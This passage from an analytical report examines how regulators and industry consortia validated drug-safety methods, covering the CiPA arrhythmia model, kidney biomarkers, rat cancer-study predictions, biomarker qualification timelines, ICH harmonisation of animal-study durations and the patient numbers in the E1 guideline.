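3. Scientists tuned the model on the 12 training drugs. They chose a score based on the net electrical charge that crosses the cell's membrane, where a lower score means more danger, and set two thresholds dividing the three risk classes.
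4. The steering committee and electrophysiologists from the programme's own ion-channel group agreed how to measure the model's performance and what would count as acceptable, good or excellent.
5. The team froze the model, the score and the thresholds, and applied them to the other 16 drugs.

Holding back the 16 drugs matters because a model with enough adjustable parameters can reproduce almost any 12 results. Its performance on drugs that weren't used to tune it is a much better guide to how it will perform on a new drug.

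The team validated the model on two sets of laboratory data, one in which technicians measured all four currents by hand and one in which an automated system measured three of them. With the manual data, the model had an 89% chance of ranking a high- or intermediate-risk drug as more dangerous than a low-risk one (95% confidence interval 84 to 95%), where guessing would give 50%. With the partly automated data, the figure was 98%. For separating high-risk drugs from all the others, the figures were 100% with the manual data and 94% with the partly automated data. The committee had set the threshold for excellent at about 90%. Across both datasets, the model scored excellent on ten measures, good on four and minimally acceptable on two.

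Those results rest on very few drugs. The ratios that Li and colleagues report imply that 11 of the 16 validation drugs were high or intermediate risk and five were low. With the manual data, the model correctly flagged ten of the 11 riskier drugs and wrongly flagged one of the five low-risk drugs, the beta blocker metoprolol. It therefore flagged riskier drugs at about 4.5 times the rate of low-risk ones, slightly under the 5 that the committee had set for "good". If the model had flagged one more low-risk drug, the ratio would have dropped to 2.3. With the automated data, it flagged no low-risk drugs, so the ratio became practically infinite (the paper gives it as 800,000).

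The mistakes also depended on the laboratory. The model got metoprolol wrong only with the manual data, and disopyramide and domperidone wrong only with the automated data. In each case, the two sets differed on how strongly the drug blocked one of the currents. For 25 of the 28 drugs, the manual measurements showed a weaker block of the late sodium current than the automated ones. Li and colleagues concluded that laboratories needed a common procedure and common quality checks. With both sets, the model mostly classified risperidone, an antipsychotic of intermediate risk, as low risk, which is more worrying than overestimating a drug's risk.

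CiPA's validation was not strictly blinded, because the drugs were well-known medicines that experts had classified using published evidence, and anyone could form an opinion of their risks. The safeguard was freezing the model beforehand. FDA scientists had tuned the model before they ran the validation, so the regulator may have had at least as much of a stake in a good result as the companies.

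Outsiders have asked whether the model needs to be so complicated. *Usefulness of Bnet, a Simple Linear Metric* tried a much simpler formula on the same 28 drugs and mentions that a few groups have raised questions about the CiPA approach. Li and colleagues had compared their score with several alternatives, including Bnet, and found that theirs generally did better. But they used all 28 drugs, including those on which they had developed their own score, and recalculated the other measures with CiPA's data. They acknowledged that this was a comparison within CiPA and didn't test the other measures as their inventors had built them.

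The joint ICH questions and answers on E14 and S7B from 2022 were more modest than the programme's ambition. They don't make the CiPA model a required test, but they give general principles for judging any model of this kind. *General Principles for the Validation of Proarrhythmia Risk Prediction Models* (Li, Mirams and colleagues, 2019), written jointly by people from the FDA, drug companies and universities, had covered the same subject. The ICH document also gives cell and animal results a larger role. If a drug neither blocks hERG at relevant concentrations nor lengthens the QT interval in animals, a company can use those findings to support its early human data and avoid a thorough QT study. *FDA's insights* treats this combined assessment as one of the major changes in the guideline's history.

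### Kidney markers from pooled company data

Doctors and toxicologists have traditionally looked for kidney damage with two blood tests, creatinine and urea nitrogen. Both react slowly and give little indication of which part of the kidney is injured. The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium, which the Critical Path Institute runs, proposed seven proteins in urine as better markers in rats. Between June 2007 and January 2008 it sent its data to the FDA and EMA, which were trying out a joint procedure for qualifying such markers.

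Novartis contributed 19 studies, Merck 20 and the FDA's laboratories four, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Final Conclusions on the Pilot Joint EMEA/FDA VXDS Experience* (2009). The researchers gave rats drugs and chemicals that harm the kidney, measured the markers, and compared them with what a pathologist saw in the kidney under a microscope. As in CiPA, a score of 1 means that a marker always ranks an injured animal above a healthy one, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance. In the Novartis studies, the scores for detecting damage to the kidney's tubules were 0.89 for a protein called KIM-1, 0.85 for clusterin, 0.75 for urea nitrogen and 0.72 for creatinine. For damage to the kidney's filters, cystatin C scored 0.90 and creatinine 0.55.

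No company could have assembled all this from its own studies, but pooling worked less well than the totals suggest. The FDA's assessment, *Review of Qualification Data for Biomarkers of Nephrotoxicity* (Blank, De Felice and colleagues, 2009), found that only two of the harmful substances, cisplatin and gentamicin, had been tested at all three sites. No harmless substance had been tested at more than two. Only Novartis had measured KIM-1 with harmless substances, and it had used just two. The FDA was also judging a package that included results from its own laboratory.

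The consortium and the reviewers disagreed about whether to count rats that had received a toxic substance but showed no visible damage. The consortium preferred to leave them out, arguing that a raised marker in such a rat might be an early warning, or that the pathologist's single slice of one kidney might have missed the injury. Both explanations are plausible, but leaving out these rats also removes many of the cases in which a marker could have given a false positive. In the subset of Merck studies that the FDA examined most closely, KIM-1 scored 0.983 with every animal included and a perfect 1.000 without these rats. The reviewers insisted on the full data because nobody had shown that a raised marker in an apparently healthy kidney predicted later damage.

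They were also concerned that the companies' pathologists knew which rats had received a toxic dose. Someone who expects damage is more likely to see it in a borderline slide, which would flatter any marker that rises with the dose. At the FDA's request, an outside pathologist re-read 256 slides from the cisplatin and gentamicin studies. On the Novartis slides the scores changed as follows, with the consortium's preferred exclusions:

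| Marker | Company pathologists | Outside pathologist |
|---|---|---|
| KIM-1 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Clusterin | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Creatinine | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Urea nitrogen | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The new markers still outperformed the old ones in the second reading, but their performance fell more. In 42% of cases, the outside pathologist disagreed with Novartis about whether the animal was injured. Bias can't explain all of the disagreement, because the outside pathologist used a different grading scale. The second reading was also only partly blinded, because Novartis hadn't shuffled or relabelled its slides. On the Merck slides, KIM-1 kept its lead, while albumin did no better than the two blood tests.

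Blank and colleagues at the FDA accepted all seven markers for voluntary use in rat studies, alongside the existing blood tests and microscopic examination of tissue. Both the FDA and EMA refused to recommend them for monitoring patients because neither agency had seen enough evidence that the markers rise and fall with the injury over time. In the FDA's experiments with mercury, the highest dose severely damaged the kidneys, but KIM-1 in the urine rose less than creatinine in the blood, possibly because the dying cells had stopped making the protein. A doctor who relied on KIM-1 alone might therefore have underestimated the damage.

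Qualification for human use took another ten years. In October 2018 the FDA qualified a combined measure of six urine markers, including KIM-1, for early trials in healthy volunteers, according to BioCentury's *FDA grants first qualification of a clinical safety biomarker* (2018). Companies were still to use it alongside the traditional tests. The regulators accepted the companies' data but not all of their conclusions, which is roughly what one would hope for from a joint body. But the rigour came largely from the reviewers, after the consortium had done its studies.

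### Predictions about rat cancer studies

Before a company can sell a medicine that people will take for six months or more, it normally has to check whether the drug causes cancer in rodents. Since 1997, when ICH's S1B guideline let companies replace one of the two long studies with a shorter one in mice, this has usually included a two-year rat study. Each rat study uses 500 to 700 animals, according to a commentary by the industry members of the ICH working group (Vahle, Dybowski and colleagues, 2024, *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study and weight of evidence assessments*). These studies often produce tumours that have no relevance to humans.

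The idea of dropping some of these studies came from industry. Scientists from American drug companies had checked old data on 182 compounds for three warning signs: suspicious tissue changes in shorter rat studies, disturbed hormones, and damage to genes. When all three were absent, the two-year study found no tumours 82% of the time. But a rule can look more accurate on old data than it really is, because the people who write it already know the results. ICH therefore asked companies to predict the results of studies that were still running.

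*ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* (Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues, 2024), the regulators' report, describes the procedure. A company sent a regulator an assessment of its drug, written without interim results, before the rat study had passed its 18th month (a deadline later changed to the 14th). The company had to place the drug in one of four categories and say whether the rat study would add anything. Regulators from the EU, the United States and Japan, later joined by Canada and Switzerland, then assessed each case independently without knowing the company or the compound. When the study was complete, they judged the tumour results without looking at the earlier prediction, then compared the two.

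Twenty-five companies submitted 49 assessments. The regulators threw out one because it contained interim data, and three others never received a final study report, which left 45. The regulators' categories compared with the results like this:

| Regulators' prediction | Tumours | No tumours | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to cause cancer in humans | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncertain, so the rat study is needed | 6 | 9 | 3 |
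| Tumours likely in rats but irrelevant to humans | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Tumours unlikely in rats or humans | 1 | 9 | 2 |

Predictions that rats would stay free of tumours were fairly good, but predictions that they would develop tumours irrelevant to humans were poor, and some tumours were of unexpected types. One drug caused leukaemia and an unforeseen thyroid tumour, but only at exposures more than 60 times those expected in patients. Bourcier and colleagues decided that such surprises didn't change their view of the risk to humans. They are probably right, but they made that judgement after seeing the results.

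The companies were much more willing than the regulators to skip the rat study. They considered it unnecessary for 31 of the 45 drugs because those drugs were unlikely to cause cancer in humans. At least one regulator agreed for 24 of the 31, and all the regulators agreed for 12, or 27% of the 45. Skipping those 12 studies would have spared 6,000 to 8,400 rats, at 500 to 700 per study. The two sides also disagreed about the results of finished studies. The regulators called eight results unclear, seven of which the companies had reported as negative. Relying on the companies' own interpretations would have made the new approach look better than it did.

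One of the drugs that everybody had cleared, a treatment for heart muscle disease and arrhythmias, turned out to cause cancer of the uterus in rats at roughly twice the exposure expected in patients. The six-month study had already shown enlarged uteruses, but neither the company nor the regulators recognised their significance. Nobody knows whether the tumours would also occur in women. This was one miss among 12 unanimous decisions, and with so few cases the true miss rate could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 40%.

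The regulators now regard an unexplained increase in the weight of reproductive organs as a possible warning of cancer. This shows what a prospective study can add, since earlier reviews of old data hadn't led anyone to apply that rule to the drug. The change also means that the final criteria differ from those the study tested. They would have caught the uterine cancer, but they were written with that case in mind, and nobody has tested them on a new set of drugs.

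ICH published the revised guideline, S1B(R1), in August 2022. A company may now submit an assessment of six factors in place of a two-year rat study:

- what the drug's target does in the body
- whether the drug acts on other targets
- tissue changes in longer toxicity studies
- effects on hormones
- damage to genes
- effects on the immune system

A company that concludes the rat study is needed can go ahead without asking anyone, but it has to convince the regulators if it wants to skip the study. Vahle and colleagues expect both sides to be cautious at first, and Bourcier and colleagues want someone to track how often the regulators agree with one another.

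### Who chose the drugs and the questions

The results of these tests depend on the drugs they include. In the rat study, companies chose which drugs to submit, and ICH had told them it particularly wanted cases where they thought a rat study was unnecessary. Bourcier and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may be biased towards such drugs, so the 27% shouldn't be read as a forecast for all new medicines. The heart studies used drugs with well-understood effects so that predictions could be checked, but a new drug may work in an unfamiliar way. Twelve of the 45 drugs in the rat study had novel targets, and the regulators unanimously cleared only two of them.

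The criteria for success were also negotiated. Li and colleagues call CiPA's performance levels "arbitrary", though the committee fixed them before it saw any results. In the rat study, regulators and industry members decided what would count as success while the study was under way, at meetings where they also discussed anonymised results. This could lead to a lenient standard even if everyone acts in good faith.

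Each proposed test was also checked against a proxy for harm to patients. IQ-CSRC shows that a small study can find the same QT effects as a large one, but not that 10 milliseconds is the right limit. Even a rule that perfectly predicted the results of the rat study would be no better than that study as a guide to human cancer. CiPA came closest to using actual harm because its risk classes were based on what had happened to people, but experts had to decide which class each drug belonged in.

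The choice of which question to study may matter most. The two heart programmes and the rat study all began with the complaint that an existing requirement was too expensive or raised too many false alarms. Only the kidney markers were meant to catch harm that existing tests missed, and companies don't have to use them. This isn't capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition, because less testing can also serve the public, and there was evidence that it would in these cases. But it suggests that companies will pay for rigorous research when it is likely to lighten their requirements. These cases can't show whether companies would also pay for a study that might make their own products harder to approve.

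Joint bodies also tend to write their own histories. *ILSI Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI)*, an organisation's account of its own work, says that the organisation's research supported S7B and that unexpected torsade from approved drugs has since been largely eliminated. That may well be true, but E14 came out in the same year as S7B, and companies had by then learned to drop hERG blockers early, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from any one body's research.

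Failures get less attention than successes. *Biomarkers in Medicines Development* counted 77 EMA procedures on biomarkers between 2008 and 2020, of which nine led to a formal qualification. The other 68 weren't all failures, because some were only requests for advice. A single company had requested three of the nine qualifications for trials of one Alzheimer's drug, so those three weren't shared tools.

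In 2016 EMA issued a letter of support for a set of markers for liver damage. Such letters encourage further research but stop short of qualification. According to *Diagnostic Biomarkers in Liver Injury by Drugs, Herbs, and Alcohol*, the agency withdrew the letter in April 2019 because of misconduct at one of the collaborating research centres. The notice of withdrawal stayed on EMA's website only briefly before both it and the original letter disappeared, so anyone who later used the site to compare successes with failures would have found neither.

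## Approval times and the pace of standard-setting

The kidney markers took more than ten years to go from the first joint submission to qualification for use in people, which counts against an arrangement meant to save time. In principle, a joint body can save time in two ways. A clear standard should speed up reviews because companies know what to submit, and pooled data should let the body finish the standard sooner than an agency working alone. Economists have studied the effect of clear rules on reviews reasonably well, though mostly with rules the FDA wrote itself. The evidence on how fast joint bodies work comes mainly from administrative records.

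### The cost of going first

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first medical device of its type to reach the FDA spent 34% longer (7.2 months) in review than the devices that followed it. This implies roughly 21 months for a follower and 28 for a pioneer. Stern roughly estimates that a delay of that length costs more than 7% of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

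Earlier studies had found the opposite for drugs, where the first entrant gets a quicker review, as in Carpenter's model. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* reports Stern's explanation that drugs are fairly similar to one another and the agency has regulated them for decades, while devices vary much more and have been regulated for less time.

Reviewers might be slow to approve a pioneer's device because they don't understand the technology, or because they haven't decided what an application for such a device should contain. Stern found that the newness of the technology had little to do with approval times, but that publishing objective guidance made a considerable difference. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that approval times for nine types of device fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, after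 the FDA issued guidance on them.

That result depends on comparing reviews before and after the guidance came out, and the FDA chose when to publish. It was unlikely to write guidance on a device before reviewing a few, and by then its staff had probably become faster anyway. Experience may therefore account for some of the six months. In an online discussion of the project, Stern (2013) also stressed that the findings apply to devices that the FDA eventually approved and didn't later withdraw for safety reasons. They can't show whether slow reviews kept dangerous devices off the market.

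Stern found that small firms were less likely to be pioneers, which makes sense if a long wait hurts them more. A standard that existed before the first application might encourage them to go first. But Stern studied agency guidance, not consortium standards. The results suggest that written requirements save time whoever writes them, so to improve on the agency, a consortium would have to write them sooner or write better ones.

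### What happens when the FDA asks for less

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class III devices usually have to submit clinical evidence for full approval. Makers of Class II devices usually show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and makers of most Class I devices only register their factory. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, the average cost of dealing with the FDA was $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II device.

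The agency sometimes moves a whole type of device into a lighter class. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, measured what happened next by comparing these devices with similar ones that stayed where they were. If patents for both groups had been rising at the same rate and then rose faster for the reclassified devices, Rogers attributed the extra rise to the change of class. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which supports the method. The main results were:

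| Outcome | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Rose by at least 140% | Rose by 62%, but not significantly in the preferred comparison |
| Firms new to medical devices | Rose by 600% in FDA submissions | Rose by 72% in patents |
| Prices of procedures using the device | No clear change | Fell by 32% |
| Serious injuries and deaths | No consistent change | Hospitalisations fell by 61 to 71% |

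The 600% increase starts from a low base, rising from one new firm per device type every ten years to about seven. The price result depends on how one matches devices to medical procedures. Rogers used a language model, and when professional medical coders did the matching instead, prices fell by only about 13%.

After medical devices moved from Class III to Class II, the least experienced quarter of firms increased their submissions by about 850%, while the most experienced quarter increased theirs by about 50%. This is good evidence for the theory that expensive requirements protect incumbents, who have already learned how to meet them. It doesn't show that incumbents sought the protection. Incumbents also entered the markets for the reclassified devices in large numbers.

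Devices became safer when the FDA stopped reviewing them, a surprising result that Rogers attributes to lawsuits. A maker of a Class II device could often defend itself in court by showing that it had complied with FDA requirements, but it lost that defence when the device moved to Class I. Two findings support this explanation. Safety improved more at large firms, which can't avoid paying damages by going bankrupt, and it didn't improve after further deregulation in 2015, when the firms had no such defence left to lose.

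The evidence on safety is weaker for devices moved from Class III to Class II, for which the FDA stopped requiring clinical evidence. Only 12 device types made this move on the FDA's initiative, and Rogers's preferred comparison suggests that hospitalisations may have risen. Discussing an earlier version of the paper, the economist Matthew Fiedler described the safety results for this group as "mixed signs, somewhat noisy" (Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*). The FDA had also picked devices that it already considered manageable. Rogers estimates that moving a device from Class III to Class II no longer reduces safety once the technology is about 30 years old, but that age is imprecise because there are so few cases.

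Class II devices rely more on written standards, and Rogers suggests that standards and lawsuits together can replace some premarket review. Moving a device to Class II brought lighter review and greater reliance on standards at the same time, so the study can't separate their effects. It also gives one example of why a regulator might want a joint body. The FDA took nearly a decade to move daily-wear contact lenses to Class II, largely because it depended on data that belonged to the manufacturers.

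### Did ICH bring medicines to patients sooner?

Companies and regulators often credit ICH with getting new drugs to more countries faster, but there is very little causal evidence for this. *Harmonizing health* (2025), by staff of the drug company Sanofi and the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science, comes closest to testing the claim. It used data from 14 multinational companies to measure how long they waited to apply in a given emerging market after a drug's first approval anywhere. It then compared each country's median wait before it became involved with ICH to its median wait in 2022.

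The wait fell by 622 days in China, 289 in Brazil and 279 in Indonesia. It also fell in Saudi Arabia and Taiwan, but rose by 12 days in Singapore, 40 in India, 43 in Malaysia and 77 in South Korea. South Korea's increase was 63%, from a wait of only about four months.

The wait before companies applied for approval fell in five places and rose in four, and the study had no comparison group of countries that stayed outside ICH. China was overhauling its drug agency around the time it joined, which could easily account for much of its improvement. A country that wants foreign medicines sooner may also join ICH and change several other policies at once. The study didn't measure whether regulators decided any faster once companies had applied. These figures therefore don't establish that ICH got drugs to patients earlier, though it may well have saved companies a great deal of duplicated work.

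### Eight markers in eighteen years

The FDA's Biomarker Qualification Program gives a more direct measure of how quickly shared methods become official. The FDA started the program in 2007, and the 2016 law gave it its current three stages. In *Hurry Up and Wait*, Collins, Allen and colleagues (2025) counted the projects in the agency's public database up to July 2025. The FDA had accepted 61 projects and qualified eight biomarkers, all reviewed under the procedure that preceded the 2016 law. About half of the accepted projects were still at the first stage.

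Reviews of the opening letter took a median of six months against a target of three. The median rose from 5.1 months to 13.4 after the FDA published its targets in 2020, though only 12 letters arrived after that date. Reviews of the study plan took a median of 14 months, at least twice as long as they should have.

Both the agency and the groups contributed to the delay. After the FDA answered the letter, the groups took a median of 32 months to submit a plan. The median was 47 months for surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for an outcome such as survival. These medians cover only projects that submitted a plan, so a typical project probably takes longer.

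The counts come from staff at Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group that wants more money for the programme, but anyone can check them against the database. The staff also note that the programme has no dedicated funding and gives groups little guidance on when they can consult the FDA during the process. Pink Sheet's *Tiered, Risk-Based Approach Could Increase US FDA Biomarker Qualification Utility* reports that a working group convened by the same organisation has since proposed qualifying markers in tiers according to risk, so that a developer could use a marker for modest purposes before all the evidence is in.

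The FDA qualified three biomarkers in the last two months of 2025, its first since 2018. According to Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives*, they were a blood test for liver injury, an AI system that helps assess liver biopsies, and bone density as a substitute for fractures. They brought the total to 11, according to AgencyIQ's *With New Incubator, FDA Aims to Bolster Biomarker Capabilities*.

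A sister programme covers questionnaires and other measures of how patients feel and function. Yang, Bousnina and colleagues, most of them at the drug company Genentech, found in *Has FDA's Drug Development Tools Qualification Program Improved Drug Development?* (2025) that seven of the programme's 86 projects had achieved qualification, after an average of six years. Three of the seven had supported the FDA's assessment of a total of 11 approved medicines, but never as the main measure of whether a drug worked. One of the three, a heart failure questionnaire, had appeared in drug reviews since 2003, 17 years before it was qualified.

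The other four came from the Critical Path Institute. They took between 5.6 and 8.4 years each, and by October 2024 none had supported an approved medicine. That may be partly because the FDA qualified them between 2017 and 2020 and drugs take years to develop. Still, a company deciding whether to join such a project could reasonably question whether it would be worth the money.

The records show that this route is slow, but they can't show that consortia are slower than an agency working alone. Nobody knows how long the FDA would have needed to develop the same tools, or whether it would have tried.

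### Bone density as a substitute for fractures

A company with a new drug for osteoporosis, which weakens the bones, traditionally had to prove that the drug prevented fractures. Fractures are rare enough that such a trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people and costs more than $500 million, according to *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*, a case history from the Washington think tank IFP. Doctors have measured bone mineral density with X-rays since the 1980s. If a rise in density reliably predicted fewer fractures, a much smaller trial would be enough.

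Regulators had good reason to be wary of relying on bone density. In the 1990s, a trial showed that fluoride made bones denser without reducing fractures, because it changed their chemistry and left them more brittle. Most later drugs work by slowing the breakdown of bone or stimulating its growth, but someone had to show that density reliably predicted fractures in patients taking them.

In 2013 a group of academics began the work with the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, a charity that brings companies and government scientists together. The project, which became known as SABRE (the Study to Advance Bone Mineral Density as a Regulatory Endpoint), didn't need any new trials because companies had already measured both density and fractures in the old ones. But the results were scattered among companies, some of which had since merged or sold the rights to their drugs. Although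 the companies were generally willing to share, their lawyers had to negotiate each transfer, and the team didn't finish assembling and analysing the data until 2018. The final collection covered 52 trials, 160,000 patients and about 15 companies, according to the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research's announcement, *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint for Use in Osteoporosis Clinical Trials* (2025).

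The team compared trials to see whether the drugs that raised bone density most also prevented the most fractures. For both spinal and non-spinal fractures, differences in at least one measure of bone density explained more than 65% of the variation in how well the treatments worked. Researchers often treat that level as strong evidence for a surrogate.

SABRE sent the FDA its letter of intent in 2018, and the agency accepted its plan in 2022. ASBMR (2024) announced in March that the FDA would rule within ten months, but the agency had not ruled by the end of January 2025. In July the FDA allowed one company, Entera Bio, to use bone density as the endpoint of its late-stage trial. The agency qualified the measure for everyone on 19 December 2025.

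FDA (2025) defines the qualified measure as the percentage change in total hip bone density after 24 months in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. This may save less time than advocates hoped. IFP cites estimates that trials would need 500 to 1,000 patients and last less than 18 months, but the qualified measure takes 24 months. The FDA says traditional fracture trials take two to five years, so most of the saving will probably come from recruiting fewer people.

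Smaller trials also reveal less about harm. Merck tested its osteoporosis drug odanacatib on more than 16,000 women. The drug prevented fractures, but the company abandoned it after a later analysis found a higher risk of stroke. A trial of 1,000 women could easily have missed that risk. Regulators can require separate safety studies, but those would use up some of the savings.

The project received about $2 million over more than a decade, some of it from the National Dairy Council. One of its leaders told IFP that hiring more people to handle the data would have sped it up. Drug companies provided most of the money but gave the work low priority, even though it could save them hundreds of millions of dollars per trial. They had readily supported the heart-rhythm study, which led to a change in FDA practice within months. This may be because nearly every new drug needed a heart-rhythm trial,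 whereas few companies had an osteoporosis drug in development, and those that did might have dropped it before the FDA ruled.

IFP found five surrogate endpoints in the programme, two of which had private sponsors. Both were measures of liver stiffness, and each sponsor owned the technology used to take the measurement. Companies will evidently pay for validation when they can sell the instrument. The validation gets done, but the sponsor also has a reason to want its own device written into the standard.

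### Why committees slow down

Too much commercial interest can also delay a standard. Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, a volunteer organisation that writes many of the internet's technical standards. In the 1980s, its members were mostly academics and government researchers. As the internet became commercial, companies sent more people, and the committees took longer to agree.

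Simcoe's model describes a committee in which each member backs its own proposal. The proposals improve over time, so some delay is worthwhile. In each round, the member with the best proposal asks the others to accept it and may offer them concessions, such as a change to the design or a cheap patent licence. A member votes for a proposal of quality $x$ if

$$\pi(x,0) + \gamma b \ge \beta V$$

Here $\pi(x,0)$ is what the member would earn if someone else's proposal became the standard, and $b$ is what the winner concedes to get the member's vote. $\gamma$ is the fraction of that concession's value that reaches the member. On the right, $V$ is the value of continuing to argue, and $\beta$ reduces it because the benefits come later.

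Suppose holding out is worth 10 to a company and the current proposal is worth 8, so the company needs another 2 to agree. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, the winner must give up 4 to provide that, or 12 if there are three such companies. If winning isn't worth that much, the committee keeps arguing, even when its members would gain overall from stopping. The delay gets longer and more wasteful as the private rewards of winning grow or as concessions become harder to make.

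To test this, Simcoe used drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003. Difficult technology could also slow a committee down, so Simcoe compared official standards, which companies were expected to follow, with documents that went through the same process but were published only as information. Companies had much less reason to fight over the informational documents. Standards took an average of 774 days and informational documents 595. In the 2010 version of the paper, Simcoe estimated that each additional percentage point of company participation added 7.8 days to the time needed for a standard, beyond any effect on informational documents. Company participation rose by about 30 points, which works out at roughly eight additional months.

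A committee might have avoided a fight by publishing a disputed standard as an informational document, which would distort the comparison. Simcoe therefore also counted formal terms such as "must" and "shall" in the first draft to estimate whether its authors had originally intended it as a standard. Drafts from academics and non-profits took three to six months longer than those from companies, perhaps because their authors had less to offer in a negotiation.

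These standards make computers work together, and no regulator led the committee. A safety standard is different, since its main beneficiaries aren't on the committee and a regulator can sometimes impose a decision. But a company has much the same incentive to hold out if one wording favours a test it already runs. At ICH, industry members could delay a text at step 2a, when they confirm the consensus. More delay could also mean a better standard, because the committee holds out for higher quality, though Simcoe warns that this may not happen if members reach agreement through compromises that spoil the design.

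SABRE had nearly the opposite problem. None of the companies stood to gain enough from the result to hurry, though they weren't fighting over rival measures of bone strength and most were willing to hand over their data.

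## Drug-testing rules before and after harmonisation

A joint body can also save companies time by requiring less testing, which records of how long its committees took won't show. Researchers look for this by comparing what each region required before ICH with what the common guideline required afterwards, and asking why the requirements changed. New data may have shown that part of an old test was useless, or the experts may have settled on whatever cost less or on a number everyone could accept.

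Rules before and after harmonisation can be compared only where an earlier rule existed. Berman (2012) points out in *The Distributional Effects of Transnational Pharmaceutical Regulation* that most ICH guidelines covered topics on which regulators previously had no guidelines. Companies also had the most reason to want long-established requirements cut, so a study of those requirements alone will probably find more loosening than there was in ICH's work as a whole.

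### Abraham and Reed's criticism

John Abraham, a sociologist at the University of Sussex, and Tim Reed used documents and interviews to study ICH's work in the 1990s. In *Trading risks for markets* (2001), they argued that harmonisation was lowering standards of drug safety and making regulators more vulnerable to capture. In their view, ICH's participants passed off political judgements as technical calculations, so nobody had to defend those judgements in public.

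In *Progress, innovation and regulatory science in drug development* (2002), Abraham and Reed examined toxicology, the testing of drugs for poisonous effects. ICH's members presented a cut in safety standards as a benefit to patients, because lighter testing would get innovative medicines to them sooner. Abraham and Reed found no scientific basis for this claim. It would be true only if the new drugs did more good than the abandoned tests would have done, which they thought highly implausible.

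Their last paper in the series, *Reshaping the carcinogenic risk assessment of medicines* (2003), concluded that ICH had sped up drug development to the detriment of cancer testing. It also suggested that regulators' past leniency might be becoming the new scientific standard, and that their expert advisers had mostly accepted ICH's conclusions uncritically.

A public research council funded at least some of this work, so the authors had no commercial reason to find fault. But evidence from interviews and documents about what people in ICH wanted doesn't establish that any patient was harmed. Much of the later criticism also comes from Abraham, so it isn't fully independent. The individual guidelines are a better test of the argument.

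### Nine months instead of twelve

Before people take a drug for long periods, companies give it to animals for months and look for damage. They normally use a rodent and a larger non-rodent, often a dog. ICH's S4 guideline sets how long these studies should last. According to the text on the website of Japan's regulator, PMDA, regulators compared their practices in 1991 and found that scientists agreed on six months for rodents but that the regions differed on non-rodents. The FDA had asked for twelve months, while EU law accepted six. S4 set the duration for non-rodents at nine months.

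The European edition of the guideline, *ICH Topic S 4 Duration of Chronic Toxicity Testing in Animals* (EMEA, now the EMA, 2006), describes fairly openly how this happened. The experts reviewed a lot of data and found differences in what shorter and longer studies had detected. Some were more concerned than others, and they couldn't agree whether the findings mattered for patients. The guideline nevertheless concludes that twelve-month studies are usually unnecessary and that studies shorter than nine months may be enough.

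Nine is exactly halfway between six and twelve, which suggests that the number was a compromise rather than a result derived from the data. Such a compromise can be reasonable when experts disagree about what the data mean.

The change cut the study by a quarter in the United States. *Transnational pharmacogovernance* suggests that other countries cut more. It lists chronic animal studies of 12 months in Japan and 18 in Canada before ICH, and six months in both afterwards, although it doesn't separate rodents from other animals. It also dates the American change to 2013, which is hard to reconcile with the FDA's publication of S4 in 1999. A company that had only sold drugs in Europe would now need a longer study if it wanted a single one for every market, although the minimum under EU law remained six months.

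ICH participants defend such changes mainly on the grounds that they prevent duplicate tests. Hiroshi Onodera of PMDA made this case in a talk that *Regulatory science* summarises, adding that separate requirements delay new drugs. The US National Academies likewise warn that conflicting requirements can expose more patients to experimental drugs and increase the number of animals used.

That is a good reason to have one rule, but it doesn't explain why the rule should be nine months. Under the European text, a company is already exempt from a six-month study if it has done a longer one. If every regulator had accepted the FDA's twelve-month study, companies could have stopped duplicating studies without reducing testing, though each study would have taken three months longer.

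The FDA kept some discretion. Its *International Conference on Harmonisation; Guidance on the Duration of Chronic Toxicity Testing* (1999), the notice that brought S4 into American practice, set out circumstances in which the agency might accept particular durations. More than 25 years later, the FDA's *CDER Streamlined Nonclinical Studies and Acceptable New Approach Methodologies (NAMs)*, a page of advice on reducing animal tests, still refers to six months for rodents and nine for non-rodents, so the cut probably hasn't caused an obvious disaster. But if a drug injured a few more patients because its animal study stopped at nine months, tracing the injuries back to S4 would be very hard.

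### How many patients, and for how long

ICH's E1 guideline, from October 1994, covers drugs for the long-term treatment of non-life-threatening conditions. It suggests that about 1,500 people should have taken such a drug, including those treated only briefly, before regulators decide whether it is safe enough to sell. Of these, 300 to 600 should have taken it for six months, and 100 for at least a year.

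A simple calculation shows what these numbers can miss. If a side effect strikes a proportion $p$ of patients, the chance of seeing no case among $n$ patients is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest rate that a trial with no cases can't rule out with 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Applied to E1, it gives:

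| Patients | Length of treatment | Side-effect rate the trials could miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | Any | 0.2% |
| 600 | Six months | 0.5% |
| 300 | Six months | 1% |
| 100 | A year | 3% |

Suppose a drug damages the liver in 1% of patients, but only after more than six months of treatment. If the company treats 100 patients for a year, there is a 37% chance that it will see no cases. If a million people then take the drug for a year, about 10,000 will suffer liver damage. The rule of three is also optimistic, because it assumes that researchers would recognise a single case as a side effect, but one heart attack among 100 older patients wouldn't make them suspect the drug.

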